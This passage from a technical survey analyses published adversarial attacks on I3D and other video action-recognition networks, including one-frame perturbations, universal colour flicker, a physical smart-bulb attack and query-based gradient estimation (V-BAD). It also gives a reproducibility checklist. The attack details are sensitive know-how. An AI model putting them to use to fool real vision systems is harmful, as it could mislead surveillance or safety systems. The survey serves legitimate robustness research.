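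| ResNet I3D (*Non-local Neural Networks*) | 5×7×7 | 2 | 2 | 32 frames, every second one of 64, 224×224 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 I3D (MMAction2) | 5×7×7 | 2 | 2 | 32 frames, every second one of 64, 224×224 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 I3D with non-local operations (*Long-Term Feature Banks*) | 5×7×7 | 1 | 1 | 32 frames, 224×224 | 1 |

The last row comes from *Long-Term Feature Banks for Detailed Video Understanding* (2018), whose network halves the number of time steps only once, in a later pooling layer. *ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* (2017) describes another mixture, a ResNet I3D with the 7×7×7 first layer of the Inception version.

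The versions also differ in which filters they inflate. The original inflates every filter larger than 1×1. A ResNet-50 block has 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions, in that order. *Non-local Neural Networks* tried inflating either the 3×3 filter to 3×3×3 or the first 1×1 filter to 3×1×1. With both options, it inflated only one filter in every two blocks because inflating more brought diminishing returns.

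Such details can determine which frames matter most to an attacker. Hwang and colleagues attacked MMAction2's version, whose five-frame filters move two frames at a time, so their outputs are centred on frames 1, 3, 5 and so on. The next pooling layer covers one time step with a stride of 2, so it drops every other output and keeps those centred on frames 1, 5, 9, up to 29. Hwang and colleagues found that the average size of the weights in the filters' five time slices was 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so most of each response comes from the last of the five frames, two after the centre. Those frames are 3, 7, 11, up to 31, the same ones where their one-frame attack worked best. The original I3D drops no time steps in its first two pooling layers, so there is no reason to expect the same pattern in it.

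The Inception I3D in GluonCV, the vision library for the MXNet framework, differs slightly from DeepMind's original because of padding, according to its documentation.

### Clean accuracy in attack studies

The next table gives the clean accuracy, in percent, of four models called I3D. The figures for the original are for its RGB stream.

| Study | Input at test time | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 | Kinetics-400 |
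|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carreira and Zisserman | Whole video, 224×224 | 95.6 | 74.8 | 71.1 (test), 72.1 (validation) |
| Jiang and colleagues | 32 frames (64 for Kinetics) | 91.3 | 63.7 | 64.7 |
| Li and colleagues | 16 frames | 71.7 | | |
| Tang and colleagues | 16 frames at 112×112 (32 at 224×224 for Kinetics) | 61.7 | 47.9 | 71.8 |

The weakest of these models misclassifies 38% of clean UCF-101 videos, while the original misclassifies 4%. Nobody has varied I3D's settings one at a time to explain the gap, but the published numbers allow some guesses.

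Jiang and colleagues started from an I3D trained on Kinetics, fine-tuned it on the two smaller datasets and sampled frames at 25 per second. They attribute their lower accuracy mainly to having fewer input frames at test time. At that rate, 32 frames last 1.28 seconds, less than a fifth of an average UCF-101 video. Their Kinetics result supports this explanation, because accuracy was still more than six points lower with 64-frame clips, which were as long as the ones the original I3D trained on. This suggests that the loss comes from using one clip instead of the whole video. Chen and colleagues found a gain of 6% to 15% from averaging over ten clips, so a loss of this size is not surprising.

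Short test clips probably don't fully explain the two lowest UCF-101 figures. A lack of Kinetics pretraining is a likely second cause. Without it, Carreira and Zisserman's RGB stream reached only 84.5% on UCF-101 and 49.8% on HMDB-51. Tang and colleagues describe training their models on the UCF-101 and HMDB-51 training videos and do not mention Kinetics pretraining. Their 47.9% on HMDB-51 is close to Carreira and Zisserman's 49.8%, but their UCF-101 accuracy is 23 points below the 84.5%, so something else must also have lowered it.

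Li and colleagues trained their I3D with MMAction2's default settings. MMAction2 offers no I3D trained on UCF-101, and its I3Ds for Kinetics start from ImageNet weights. If they kept that starting point, their model also lacked Kinetics pretraining. The same recipe reached 91.2% on the gesture dataset Jester, the highest accuracy among their four victim models, so the network was working. Jester has many more training clips than UCF-101, which would make pretraining less important.

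The C3D that Tang and colleagues trained provides a rough control. It scored 83.5% on UCF-101 and 66.8% on HMDB-51, far above their I3D, on clips of 16 frames at 112×112 pixels, the size C3D was designed for. On Kinetics, where I3D got 32 frames at 224×224, I3D scored 71.8% and C3D 59.5%. Input size may not explain all of this, because C3D can hardly have reached 83.5% from random weights when Carreira and Zisserman's version reached about 50% that way. It probably started from weights trained on another video dataset, in which case the comparison mixes input size with pretraining.

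Small clips cause specific problems for I3D. The original network halves height and width five times, so a 112×112 frame becomes a 4×4 grid. The last pooling layer has a 7×7 window, which doesn't fit, so anyone using such clips has to change that layer. People and objects also appear at half the size they had in training, unless the network is retrained. A 16-frame clip shrinks to two time steps before the final pooling, both in the original network and in the ResNet version from *Non-local Neural Networks*. One team in *ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* got better results from Inception I3D with 96 frames than with 64.

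The spacing of the frames matters as well as their number. At 25 frames per second, 16 consecutive frames cover 0.64 seconds. Taking every fourth frame extends this to about 2.5 seconds and makes the movements between neighbouring frames four times as large. Tang and colleagues write that they "resized" every clip to 16 frames, which could mean taking consecutive frames, taking every fourth frame, or selecting frames from the whole video.

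Tang and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy on Kinetics for their I3D, seven points higher than Jiang and colleagues report for theirs, with half as many frames. Tang and colleagues took the Kinetics weights from the MXNet project, and 71.8% may be an accuracy averaged over many clips, not the accuracy on the 32-frame clips they attacked. A paper should state which of the two it reports.

### One clip or the whole video

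Published accuracies for I3D almost always come from many clips per video. An older version of MMAction2's documentation, *Action Recognition Models*, lists its ResNet-50 I3D at 72.68%, tested on 320×3 frames per video. This matches ten 32-frame clips with three crops each, or 30 inputs. The model processed 1.7 videos per second, so a query attack that sent it 5,000 queries would take about 49 minutes per video, which is a good reason for attack studies to use a single clip.

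Testing on a single clip lowers the victim's accuracy and also makes the attack easier. When a system averages the scores of 30 inputs, fooling the network on one clip may not give the video a wrong label. A single-clip study therefore measures the robustness of the network, and its success rates may be too high for a system that averages over the video.

### How clean accuracy affects an attack's score

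Attackers normally start from videos that the victim classifies correctly. Jiang and colleagues picked one such video at random from each class, and Tang and colleagues picked 100 from each dataset. Pony and colleagues excluded misclassified videos and what they call "over-fitted entries", but they did not define the term precisely enough for others to rebuild the same set.

Dropping misclassified videos is sensible, but the resulting success rate doesn't reflect the victim's clean accuracy. Tang and colleagues report a 74% success rate on UCF-101 for an I3D with a clean accuracy of 61.7%, so the model's robust accuracy is about 0.617 × 0.26, or 16%. At the same success rate, the original RGB stream would have a robust accuracy of about 25%. Readers can only calculate robust accuracy if the study reports both the success rate and the clean accuracy.

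Attacking only the videos a model classifies correctly also changes the test set. A weak model gets mostly easy videos right, so two target models with different clean accuracies are tested on different videos. To compare them fairly, a study can attack only the videos that both classify correctly.

Li and colleagues did not find that less accurate victims were easier to fool. On UCF-101, untargeted attacks needed the fewest queries against SlowFast, their most accurate victim, and the most against TPN, which was 11 points less accurate.

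### What the clip size does to the budget

An L-infinity budget limits each pixel value separately, so the total change it allows grows with the size of the clip. One way to measure the total is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker changes all n values by ε, the L2 norm is ε√n.

Pony and colleagues gave I3D 90-frame clips at 224×224 pixels, and gave R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D 16-frame clips at 112×112. The calculation below uses ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

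| | I3D | R3D, MC3 and R(2+1)D | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in a clip | 90 × 224 × 224 × 3 = 13,547,520 | 16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 | 22.5 |
| Largest L2 change | 8 × 3,681 ≈ 29,446 | 8 × 776 ≈ 6,208 | 4.7 |

The same ε therefore allows an L2 change about 4.7 times as large on I3D as on the smaller clip. Matching the two would mean lowering ε for I3D from 8 to about 1.7.

This does not make I3D 4.7 times easier to fool. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of a perturbation grows with the number of inputs if the average weight stays the same. A video network averages its final responses over positions and time, so each input value tends to have less influence on the result in a larger clip. The experiments of Pony and colleagues also show no clear advantage for the attacker on the larger input. With a limit of 10% of the pixel range, their universal flickering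 perturbation fooled I3D on 58.4% of videos, R3D on 70.4%, MC3 on 55.3% and R(2+1)D on 47.2%. However, flickering adds one colour offset to each whole frame, and an attack that can change every pixel separately might benefit more from the extra values. In either case, using the same ε for two clip sizes makes only the limit per pixel equal.

The number itself is easy to misread because studies use different scales.

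| Study | Budget as reported | On a 0-to-255 scale | On a −1-to-1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale | 12.75 | 0.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 8, 10 and 16 on a 0-to-255 scale | 8, 10 and 16 | 0.063, 0.078 and 0.125 |
| Hwang and colleagues | 2 to 16 on a 0-to-255 scale | 2 to 16 | 0.016 to 0.125 |
| Pony and colleagues | 5% to 20% of the pixel range | 12.75 to 51 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

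DeepMind's I3D takes pixel values from −1 to 1. An attacker who applies the ε = 0.05 from Jiang and colleagues directly to that input allows only half the intended change, because the range is 2 wide instead of 1. Some other models subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, so the attacker has to divide ε by the same standard deviation.

### Why incompatible inputs block transfer tests

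Because I3D's clip size differed from that of the other networks, Pony and colleagues left it out when they tested whether perturbations made for one network fooled the others.

The main obstacle to transferring a flickering attack between R3D and I3D is the number of frames. The perturbation applies a single colour offset to each whole frame, so it fits frames of any size, but a pattern made for R3D has 16 offsets and I3D's clip has 90 frames. The attacker could repeat the pattern about five and a half times, which would make the colour jump wherever the pattern restarts, or stretch it, which would slow the flicker. If the attack then failed on I3D, the cause might be the change to the pattern rather than a difference between the networks. Transferring a pattern from I3D to R3D would mean cutting 90 offsets to 16 and losing most of the perturbation.

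An ordinary perturbation has a different value for every pixel, so enlarging it from 112×112 to 224×224 also smooths out fine detail that the attack may depend on.

Researchers can avoid this by giving all the victim models clips of the same length. Li and colleagues gave all four of theirs 16-frame clips, which made the models easier to compare but left I3D with the lowest clean accuracy on UCF-101. Researchers can also design a perturbation that doesn't depend on clip length. Tang and colleagues repeat a single image over every frame, so only its height and width need adjusting when the perturbation moves from C3D to I3D. Neither solution suits a study of flicker on the standard I3D, because the standard I3D needs long clips and flicker must change over time.

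### Checklist before the first attack

1. Record the exact checkpoint: the base network, the library and its version, the training data and the starting weights. OpenVINO gives a good model for this, naming the commit of DeepMind's code and the versions of the packages with which it tested its conversion. A link to a paper isn't enough, as the six I3Ds in MMAction2 show.
2. Reproduce the published accuracy before changing anything, using the same number of clips and crops per video as the publisher. Use enough videos. OpenVINO lists its converted model's accuracy on the Kinetics-400 validation set and, separately, on a random subset of 400 of those videos. A sample of 400 leaves a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The roughly 18,000 Kinetics validation videos that remain online reduce it to less than one point.
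3. Fix the frame sampling, and write down the frame rate, the number of frames, the spacing between them, the starting frame and the crop. Random crops and random starting points belong in training. If they stay switched on during the attack, the victim's label can change for reasons unrelated to the perturbation.
4. Measure clean accuracy again with exactly these settings, and report it next to the published figure. If it is far lower, find out why before attacking the model.
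5. Attack only videos that the victim classifies correctly under the same settings, and publish the list. When comparing victims, use the videos that all of them get right.
6. Report ε together with its pixel scale and the clip size, and check the largest change in the finished video after converting it back to ordinary 0-to-255 values.

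## Attacks that use the model's gradients

An attacker who has the model's weights can run I-FGSM or PGD on all the frames of a clip at once, and this nearly always works. Chen and colleagues (2019) perturbed UCF-101 videos one at a time, fooling a ResNet I3D on 100% of them and an Inception I3D on 99.5%. Researchers have therefore mostly worked on harder versions of the problem, such as changing very little of the video or finding one perturbation that works on any video.

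### The first white-box attacks

Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, tried to change as few frames as possible. They attacked networks with a recurrent layer, such as an LSTM, on 40-frame videos. Their method raises the loss while penalizing the sum of the L2 norms of the perturbation in each frame. A perturbation with norm 5 in a single frame has a penalty of 5, while one with norms 3 and 4 in two frames has a penalty of 7, although both have an overall L2 norm of 5. The search therefore tends to leave most frames unchanged.

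On UCF-101, perturbing the first 8 frames fooled the LSTM network on every video. Perturbing four frames was enough for 91.8% of videos, and one frame for 59.7%. Wei and colleagues credit the recurrent layer, which carries the effect of a perturbed frame into later, clean ones. They also tested a version that averages the frames' outputs instead of using a recurrent layer. With the first 20 frames perturbed, the attack fooled the LSTM network on 100% of videos and the averaging network on 87.3%, so most of its success did not depend on the recurrent layer.

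In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), Li, Song and colleagues studied attacks on a system that runs C3D on 16-frame clips from a live stream. The main difficulty was timing, because the best perturbation for a frame depends on its position in the clip, and an attacker can't know at which frame each clip begins. The perturbation computed for a frame when it was fifth in a clip had a correlation of only 0.39 with the one computed when the same frame was ninth.

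One attack trains a generator network to produce a universal perturbation that makes C3D miss a chosen action but still recognise the others. Training shifts the perturbation cyclically by every possible number of frames, to make it work from any starting point. For the action "applying lipstick", the attack succeeded on 84% of clips on average across all starting points, compared with 68% when trained without shifts. C3D still labelled about 88% of the clips of other actions correctly.

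### Attacking optical flow

Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers*, computed optical flow with the neural network FlowNet2 so that gradients could reach the video frames. Their victim was the flow stream of a two-stream network, which turns 11 frames into 10 flow fields. Frame n affects two of those fields, X_{n−1} and X_n, so its gradient has two parts:

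∂L/∂x_n = (∂L/∂X_{n−1})(∂X_{n−1}/∂x_n) + (∂L/∂X_n)(∂X_n/∂x_n).

The first and last frames each affect only one field.

The strongest attack perturbed the frame with the largest average gradient, recomputed the gradients, moved on to the next frame, and stopped once the label changed. With ε = 0.005, about 1.3 on the 0-to-255 scale if pixel values run from 0 to 1, accuracy on UCF-101 clips fell from 74.0% to 3.8%. Successful attacks changed about three of the 11 frames on average. A single FGSM step on all 11 frames left accuracy at 25.7%, so recomputing the gradient mattered more than changing every frame.

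The perturbations were much less effective against classifiers that used other flow algorithms. At ε = 0.005, the same attack lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used TV-L1 only from 69.6% to 62.5%. With ε seven times as large, accuracy fell to 23.8%. I3D's flow stream also takes TV-L1 flow, so an attacker would face the same obstacle, though Inkawhich and colleagues did not attack I3D.

### Perturbing one frame of I3D

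I3D has no recurrent layer to carry a perturbation from one frame to the next, but Hwang and colleagues tested whether changing a single frame would still fool it. They attacked a ResNet-50 I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN on 32-frame clips from 4,000 Kinetics-400 test videos, ten chosen at random for each label.

One study ran I-FGSM for 30 steps on one frame and left the other 31 unchanged. Each step changed pixel values by ε/30, so the total change to a value could reach ε only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. This makes the attack fairly weak for its ε. The study repeated it at every frame position to find where each network was most vulnerable.

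The table gives the share of videos on which the attack succeeded at that position. The last column gives their results from running the sparse attack by Wei and colleagues on the same networks.

| Network | Weakest frame | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% | 81% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 72% |
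| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% | 68% |

On I3D, the attack succeeded on 83% of the videos with changes of at most 2 levels out of 255 to a single frame. Hwang and colleagues define the attack for correctly classified clips, but they do not state whether they removed misclassified videos from the random sample. If they kept those videos, the success rates include some of the network's ordinary errors.

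The attacked frame is on screen for only 33 or 40 milliseconds. To test whether people notice it, Hwang and colleagues showed 15 viewers 48 pairs of original and perturbed videos, each for three seconds. The viewers reported a difference less often than for pairs of identical videos. They easily noticed the larger perturbations when they saw the perturbed frame as a still image. The test covers few kinds of scenes because the 48 pairs came from only four source videos.

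### Why every fourth frame is weak

On I3D, the attack worked best on every fourth frame, from frame 3 to frame 31. Hwang and colleagues attribute this to the two early strides, which leave only eight outputs, and to the first layer's uneven weights. The last of the five time slices in that layer's filters holds about 59% of the total weight.

Adding up the weights that apply to each frame in the eight remaining outputs gives the following.

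| Frames | Filter slices that cover them | Total average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 7, …, 27 | Fifth and first | 0.11 |
| 31 | Fifth | 0.10 |
| 2, 6, …, 30 | Fourth | 0.03 |
| 1, 5, …, 29 | Third | 0.02 |
| 4, 8, …, 28 | Second | 0.01 |
| 32 | None | 0 |

The attack worked best on exactly the frames with the largest totals. By the same arithmetic, which assumes two frames of padding at each end, frame 32 cannot affect the label. The totals don't explain why frame 31 is slightly weaker than the rest of its group.

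Other results support this explanation. Hwang and colleagues found the same weak frames when they added uniform random noise of up to 64 levels to a single frame, so the pattern does not depend on the gradient method. Perturbations computed for one weak frame also tended to work when moved to another. In ir-CSN, whose first convolution and pooling layer have no temporal stride, all frames were similarly weak, and at ε = 16 attacking even the least vulnerable frame fooled the model on 75.4% of videos.

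Still, the three networks differ in many other ways, and Hwang and colleagues did not retrain I3D with different strides to isolate the cause. The weight sizes also come from one checkpoint. Another ResNet I3D with the same strides could have its largest weights in a different slice, which would move the weak frames but keep them four apart.

### What should differ in Inception I3D

Hwang and colleagues did not attack the original Inception I3D, so the following is an inference from its layers. Its first convolution covers seven frames with a stride of 2, and its first two pooling layers do not shorten the clip. Each frame away from the ends of the clip therefore affects three or four of the first layer's outputs, all of which reach the next layers. In the ResNet version, each frame affects at most two.

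With TensorFlow's padding, the filter's first, third, fifth and seventh slices always fall on odd-numbered frames, and the other three fall on even-numbered frames. Any pattern from the first layer should therefore repeat every two frames. If the seven slices had equal weights, odd frames would count only a third more than even ones. In the ResNet version, leaving out frame 32, the strongest and weakest groups differ by a factor of eleven.

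Unequal weights across the slices would widen the gap. Carreira and Zisserman's published filter images show that the slices differ after training, but not how large the weights in each slice are. Later pooling layers also shorten the clip and could add a pattern that repeats every four or eight frames, though it would probably be weaker because earlier convolutions have already mixed neighbouring frames.

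The same reasoning applies to other networks called I3D. The inflated ResNet-50 in *ActivityNet Challenge 2017 Summary* has the same early strides as the Inception version, so its pattern should also repeat every two frames. The network in *Long-Term Feature Banks for Detailed Video Understanding* has no temporal stride in its first two layers, so those layers should not produce this pattern.

Changing one frame may not fool every I3D. In *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*, Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) limited earlier attacks to a single frame and ran them on an I3D with 71.2% accuracy on UCF-101. The sparse attack by Wei and colleagues succeeded on 10.1% of videos and a one-frame colour change on 1.2%. Hwang and colleagues report an 81% success rate for the sparse attack on their I3D. The two studies differ in dataset, network and probably the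 number of frames changed, so early strides are only one possible reason for the difference in success rates.

The results of Chen and colleagues also suggest that findings on one I3D may not hold for another. Their universal perturbations, added to the videos' own frames, fooled the ResNet I3D on 95.4% of UCF-101 videos and the Inception I3D on 2.6%. But only the Inception version had been trained on Kinetics, and the perturbation used against it was about half as large on average, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the layers.

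A researcher could test the inference with little computation. Hwang and colleagues found that random noise and 100 clips were enough to locate the frames most vulnerable to attack, and the same procedure would work on Inception I3D.

### One frame for every video

Hwang and colleagues also made universal versions of this attack, which use the same perturbation for every video instead of computing a new one for each. They averaged the gradient over 100 to 1,500 videos at each of 100 steps, then tested the perturbations on 1,000 other videos. The universal versions needed much larger perturbation budgets (ε), from 32 to 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. When the gradient was averaged over 1,500 videos and ε was 32, perturbing a single frame succeeded on more than 80% of videos for all three networks.

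Computing the perturbation from all eight weak frames together and adding it only to the weakest one made the attack stronger. With 500 or 1,000 videos, this version succeeded on more than 90% of videos for both I3D and SlowFast at every budget tested. The viewer test stopped at ε = 16, so it does not show that people would miss larger perturbations.

An attacker targeting a live stream also does not know which frame a clip will start on. Li and colleagues had handled this by training on every shift, but Hwang and colleagues used the regular spacing of the weak frames. They added the universal perturbation to four frames in every 32, for example frames 1, 10, 19 and 24. These numbers leave remainders of 1, 2, 3 and 0 when divided by 4, so one of the four frames lands on a weak position wherever the clip begins. When the perturbation was computed from 1,000 videos, the attack succeeded more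 than 70% of the time on both networks. The attack depends on the four-frame pattern, so it may not work on an I3D without that pattern.

### Flickering colour

Pony and colleagues changed every frame much more simply, by adding one colour offset to the whole frame, so the video appears to flicker. Each offset consists of three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the perturbation for Inception I3D's 90-frame clip has 270 numbers. An attacker who perturbs a single 224×224 frame pixel by pixel can choose 150,528 numbers.

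They found the offsets by using the Adam optimiser to minimise

λ(β₁D₁ + β₂D₂) + the average of ℓ over the videos,

where ℓ measures how far the attack is from succeeding, D₁ and D₂ measure how visible the flicker is, and λ, β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each part. By default, λ was 1 and both β values were 0.5.

The term ℓ depends on the gap g between the probability p of the correct label and that of the most probable wrong label:

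g = p(correct) − p(best wrong label) + m, and ℓ = max(0, min(g²/m, g)).

Here m is the lead the attacker wants the wrong label to have, for example 0.05. If the correct label has probability 0.60 and the most probable wrong label has 0.30, g and ℓ are both 0.35. If the wrong label leads by 0.43 to 0.40, g is 0.02 and ℓ is 0.008. Once the lead reaches 0.05, ℓ is zero and the optimiser only has to make the flicker less visible. In one attack that Pony and colleagues plotted, the flicker grew until the label changed at step 40 and then shrank while the wrong label kept its lead.

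D₁, the thickness penalty, is the average squared offset. D₂, the roughness penalty, adds the average squared change from one frame to the next to the average squared change in that change:

D₁ = (1/3T) Σ δ², D₂ = (1/3T) Σ (δ′)² + (1/3T) Σ (δ″)²,

where T is the number of frames, δ the offsets, and δ′ and δ″ their first and second differences over time.

The offsets [2, −2, 2, −2] and [2, 2, −2, −2] on four frames both have a thickness penalty of 4. If all three colours follow the same pattern and the last frame wraps round to the first, as in the paper's formula, the roughness penalty is 80 (16 + 64) for the first pattern and 24 (8 + 16) for the second.

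The thickness and roughness penalties conflict. For a video of someone juggling, Pony and colleagues computed one perturbation with only the thickness penalty and another with only the roughness penalty. The average offset was 2.97% of the pixel range with the thickness penalty and 7.45% with the roughness penalty. They judged the second perturbation less noticeable despite its larger offsets, because the offsets changed more slowly.

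Perturbations made for single videos fooled I3D every time, with an average offset of 1.0% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. Against R(2+1)D, the attack succeeded on 93.0% of videos, with an average offset of 2.4%.

### Universal flicker against random flicker

For the universal version, Pony and colleagues computed one set of offsets from about 20,000 Kinetics validation videos and tested it on 5,000 test videos. They capped each offset at 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the pixel range. With the 20% cap, the offsets can reach 51 levels in either direction, and on I3D they averaged 15.5% of the range, or about 40 levels.

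Flicker this strong could confuse a classifier without any optimisation, so Pony and colleagues compared the computed pattern with random flicker. One kind jumped at random between the pattern's lowest and highest offsets. Another shuffled the pattern's offsets across frames and colours. The table gives success rates at the 20% cap. Its last column is for patterns computed on another network of the R3D family.

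| Network attacked | Universal flicker | Random extremes | Shuffled pattern | Best transferred pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0% | 48.0% | 42.0% | Not tested |
| R3D | 90.3% | 54.6% | 57.6% | 74.6%, from R(2+1)D |
| R(2+1)D | 79.0% | 42.0% | 39.0% | 58.5%, from R3D |
| MC3 | 77.1% | 44.0% | 47.1% | 60.7%, from R3D |

Strong random flicker therefore fools I3D about half as often as the computed flicker, which reaches 93.0%. Optimisation adds 45 percentage points, and the result for the shuffled pattern shows that the arrangement of the offsets matters as well as their size. At the 5% cap, the computed flicker fooled I3D on 26.2% of videos, compared with 12.2% for random extremes.

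The transfer results also look weaker when compared with the random baseline. At the 20% cap, patterns from one network in the R3D family succeeded on another between 55.8% and 74.6% of the time, but the best transferred pattern for each network beat the best random flicker by only 14 to 17 percentage points. At the 5% cap, a pattern from R(2+1)D fooled MC3 on 18.4% of videos, hardly more than the 17.4% for random extremes. The three networks also share a layout and training data, which should make transfer between them easier than to an unrelated network.

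### The light bulb test

A lamp can produce a flicker of uniform colour, so Pony and colleagues tried the attack in a real room with a Wi-Fi-controlled bulb. A camera filmed a person at 25 frames per second, and a computer ran I3D twice a second on the most recent 90 frames.

They first needed a pattern that works from any starting frame, so they shifted the offsets cyclically by a random amount at each training step, much as Li and colleagues had done for C3D. This lowered the success rate of the universal attack on I3D from 93.0% to 83.1% in the digital test and raised the average offset to 18.0% of the pixel range. They also made the pattern smoother, because a bulb takes time to change brightness. Since the offsets can be negative, they set the bulb to about half its maximum brightness so that it could dim as well as brighten. Finally, they calibrated the colours to allow for differences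 between the bulb and the camera.

In one version of the test, they recorded the scene without the attack, computed a pattern for that recording and played the pattern in a similar scene, where the person's position and clothes could differ. In one example, I3D's top label changed from "ironing" to "drawing" while the bulb was flickering. The change took time because the 90-frame input needs 3.6 seconds to fill with attacked frames. The other version used the universal pattern, which requires no earlier recording of the scene.

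Pony and colleagues demonstrate the attack with videos but do not report a success rate over repeated trials, so the test shows that the attack can work in a room but not how often. They had full access to I3D's weights and controlled the lighting. A bulb also cannot add the same offset to every pixel, because dark or distant surfaces reflect less of its light, and daylight would weaken its effect.

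People in the room can see the universal pattern. Pony and colleagues suggest that it could still be a threat where nobody is watching, or where a viewer would mistake the flicker for a lighting fault. They describe the weaker flicker made for a single video as unnoticeable in some cases, but viewers in Hwang and colleagues' test easily detected a flickering attack.

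## Attacks that use only queries or a substitute model

An attacker without the victim's weights has to query the victim or craft the perturbation on a substitute model and transfer it. Researchers have run query attacks on I3D but have tested the main transfer attacks mostly on later networks.

### How V-BAD estimates a gradient

Estimating a gradient by changing one input value at a time would take about 4.8 million queries for a 32-frame clip at 224×224 pixels. V-BAD, the attack by Jiang and colleagues, makes do with 48. It repeats four steps:

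1. Pass every frame through three ImageNet classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169) and compute how to change each pixel to push the frame's internal features towards a goal. In an untargeted attack the goal is random noise. In a targeted attack it is the features of a video with the desired label. Keep only the signs, which gives a pattern of +1s and −1s.
2. Divide the pattern on each frame into an 8×8 grid of patches. A 32-frame clip then has 2,048 patches.
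3. Query the victim to estimate one weight per patch, which measures how the loss would change if the attacker added that patch's pattern to the video.
4. Multiply each patch by its weight, take the signs, and use them for one PGD step.

For the third step, V-BAD uses natural evolution strategies (NES), a way of estimating gradients from random trials. The attacker draws 24 random sets of patch weights and queries the victim twice for each, once with the weighted patterns added to the video and once with them subtracted. The estimate is

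v = (1/λσ) Σ δₖ · ℓ(x + σ · Uδₖ),

where λ = 48 is the number of trials, δₖ is the set of weights in trial k (a subtracted set counts as −δₖ), U holds the patch patterns and σ sets the size of the trial change. The loss ℓ is one that the attacker wants to lower, such as the logarithm of the correct label's probability. If adding a set brings that probability from 0.60 down to 0.58 and subtracting it brings it up to 0.62, the attacker has found a useful direction. Averaging over all the trials shows which patches were responsible.

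PGD uses only signs, so a weight's sign determines whether the attacker adds or subtracts the patch's pattern, and its size has no effect on the step. For example, suppose two patches have the patterns [+1, −1] and [+1, +1] and the weights 0.2 and −0.7, and the step size is 2. The first weight is positive, so adding the first pattern would raise ℓ. The attacker therefore subtracts it, changing the pixels by −2 and +2. The second weight is negative, so the attacker adds the second pattern, changing both pixels by +2.

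A targeted attack is harder because the victim model returns only its top label and that label's probability. If the target label is "bowling", for example, the attacker can't measure progress towards it while the top label is something else. V-BAD therefore starts from a real bowling video and gradually moves it closer to the original video, shrinking the allowed difference from the full pixel range to 5% of it. At each stage, it keeps a change only if "bowling" is still the top label.

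To measure how much the image classifiers help, Jiang and colleagues ran versions of V-BAD on 20 categories of UCF-101. With patterns from all three classifiers, the attack always succeeded and averaged 49,797 queries. It averaged 57,361 with one classifier and 107,499 with random signs. A fixed pattern of +1s averaged 51,786 queries but succeeded only 70% of the time. That average excludes the failures, so it overstates the pattern's efficiency.

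### I3D against the LSTM network

The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack, with a perturbation budget of 5% of the pixel range. The middle column is for a simpler variant that uses no image classifiers and groups pixels at random.

| Dataset | Victim | V-BAD, untargeted | Variant without image classifiers, untargeted | V-BAD, targeted (success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
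| UCF-101 | I3D | 3,642 | 5,143 | 60,687 (98.0%) |
| UCF-101 | LSTM network | 784 | 8,674 | 84,294 (93.1%) |
| HMDB-51 | I3D | 1,152 | 1,863 | 34,260 (96.8%) |
| HMDB-51 | LSTM network | 197 | 684 | 44,944 (98.0%) |
| Kinetics-400 | I3D | 1,012 | 1,496 | 54,528 (100%) |
| Kinetics-400 | LSTM network | 293 | 1,181 | 70,897 (97.0%) |

V-BAD's untargeted attacks all succeeded, but they needed three to six times as many queries on I3D as on the LSTM network. Targeted attacks, however, needed fewer queries on I3D. Jiang and colleagues give two reasons for this reversal. They think the LSTM network's lower accuracy protects it from targeted attacks, and they expect patterns from ImageNet classifiers to transfer better to its 2D image network than to I3D's 3D filters.

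V-BAD's results support the point about transfer. In untargeted attacks, V-BAD used 71% to 91% fewer queries than the simpler variant on the LSTM network, but only 29% to 38% fewer on I3D. In targeted attacks on the LSTM network with UCF-101, V-BAD succeeded on 93.1% of videos and the variant on 45.5%. The LSTM network processes frames with a ResNet-101 that started from ImageNet weights, so it is closely related to the classifiers that supplied the patterns. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of transfer, because V-BAD also uses square patches while the variant groups pixels at random.

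On HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, untargeted attacks needed fewer queries against the LSTM network than against I3D even without the image classifiers, so transfer doesn't fully explain the difference. The LSTM network also uses only one frame in five, which may make it easier to disturb.

The argument about accuracy is based on two victims, and results from the later attack GEO-TRAP only partly support it. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on four networks trained on the gesture dataset Jester, whose clean accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. The average number of queries still ranged from 6,198 for C3D to 41,294 for TPN, with I3D at 19,542. On UCF-101, the two most accurate victims were the easiest to push to a chosen label, as Jiang and colleagues would predict. But the attack succeeded on only 40.0% of videos for TPN, compared with 74.6% for I3D, even though TPN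 was slightly more accurate.

### How rough the estimate is

Jiang and colleagues also used cosine similarity to compare V-BAD's estimates with the victim's true gradient on 50 UCF-101 videos. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The pattern from the image classifiers scored −0.00027 before the weights were applied and 0.0047 afterwards. Jiang and colleagues call the first value a large negative similarity and suggest a big gap between image and video models. But the similarity of two random vectors of 4.8 million numbers is typically about 0.0005 away from 0, so it is safer to say that the pattern as a whole is unrelated to the gradient.

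The pattern can still be useful patch by patch. If it agrees with the gradient on half the patches and opposes it on the other half, the similarity over the whole clip is zero, but reversing the opposing half gives a good direction. The patch weights are meant to do this. Even so, a similarity of 0.0047 is a poor match, and the attack works because it takes many steps. Each step uses 48 queries, so an untargeted attack on I3D that uses 3,642 queries takes about 76 steps.

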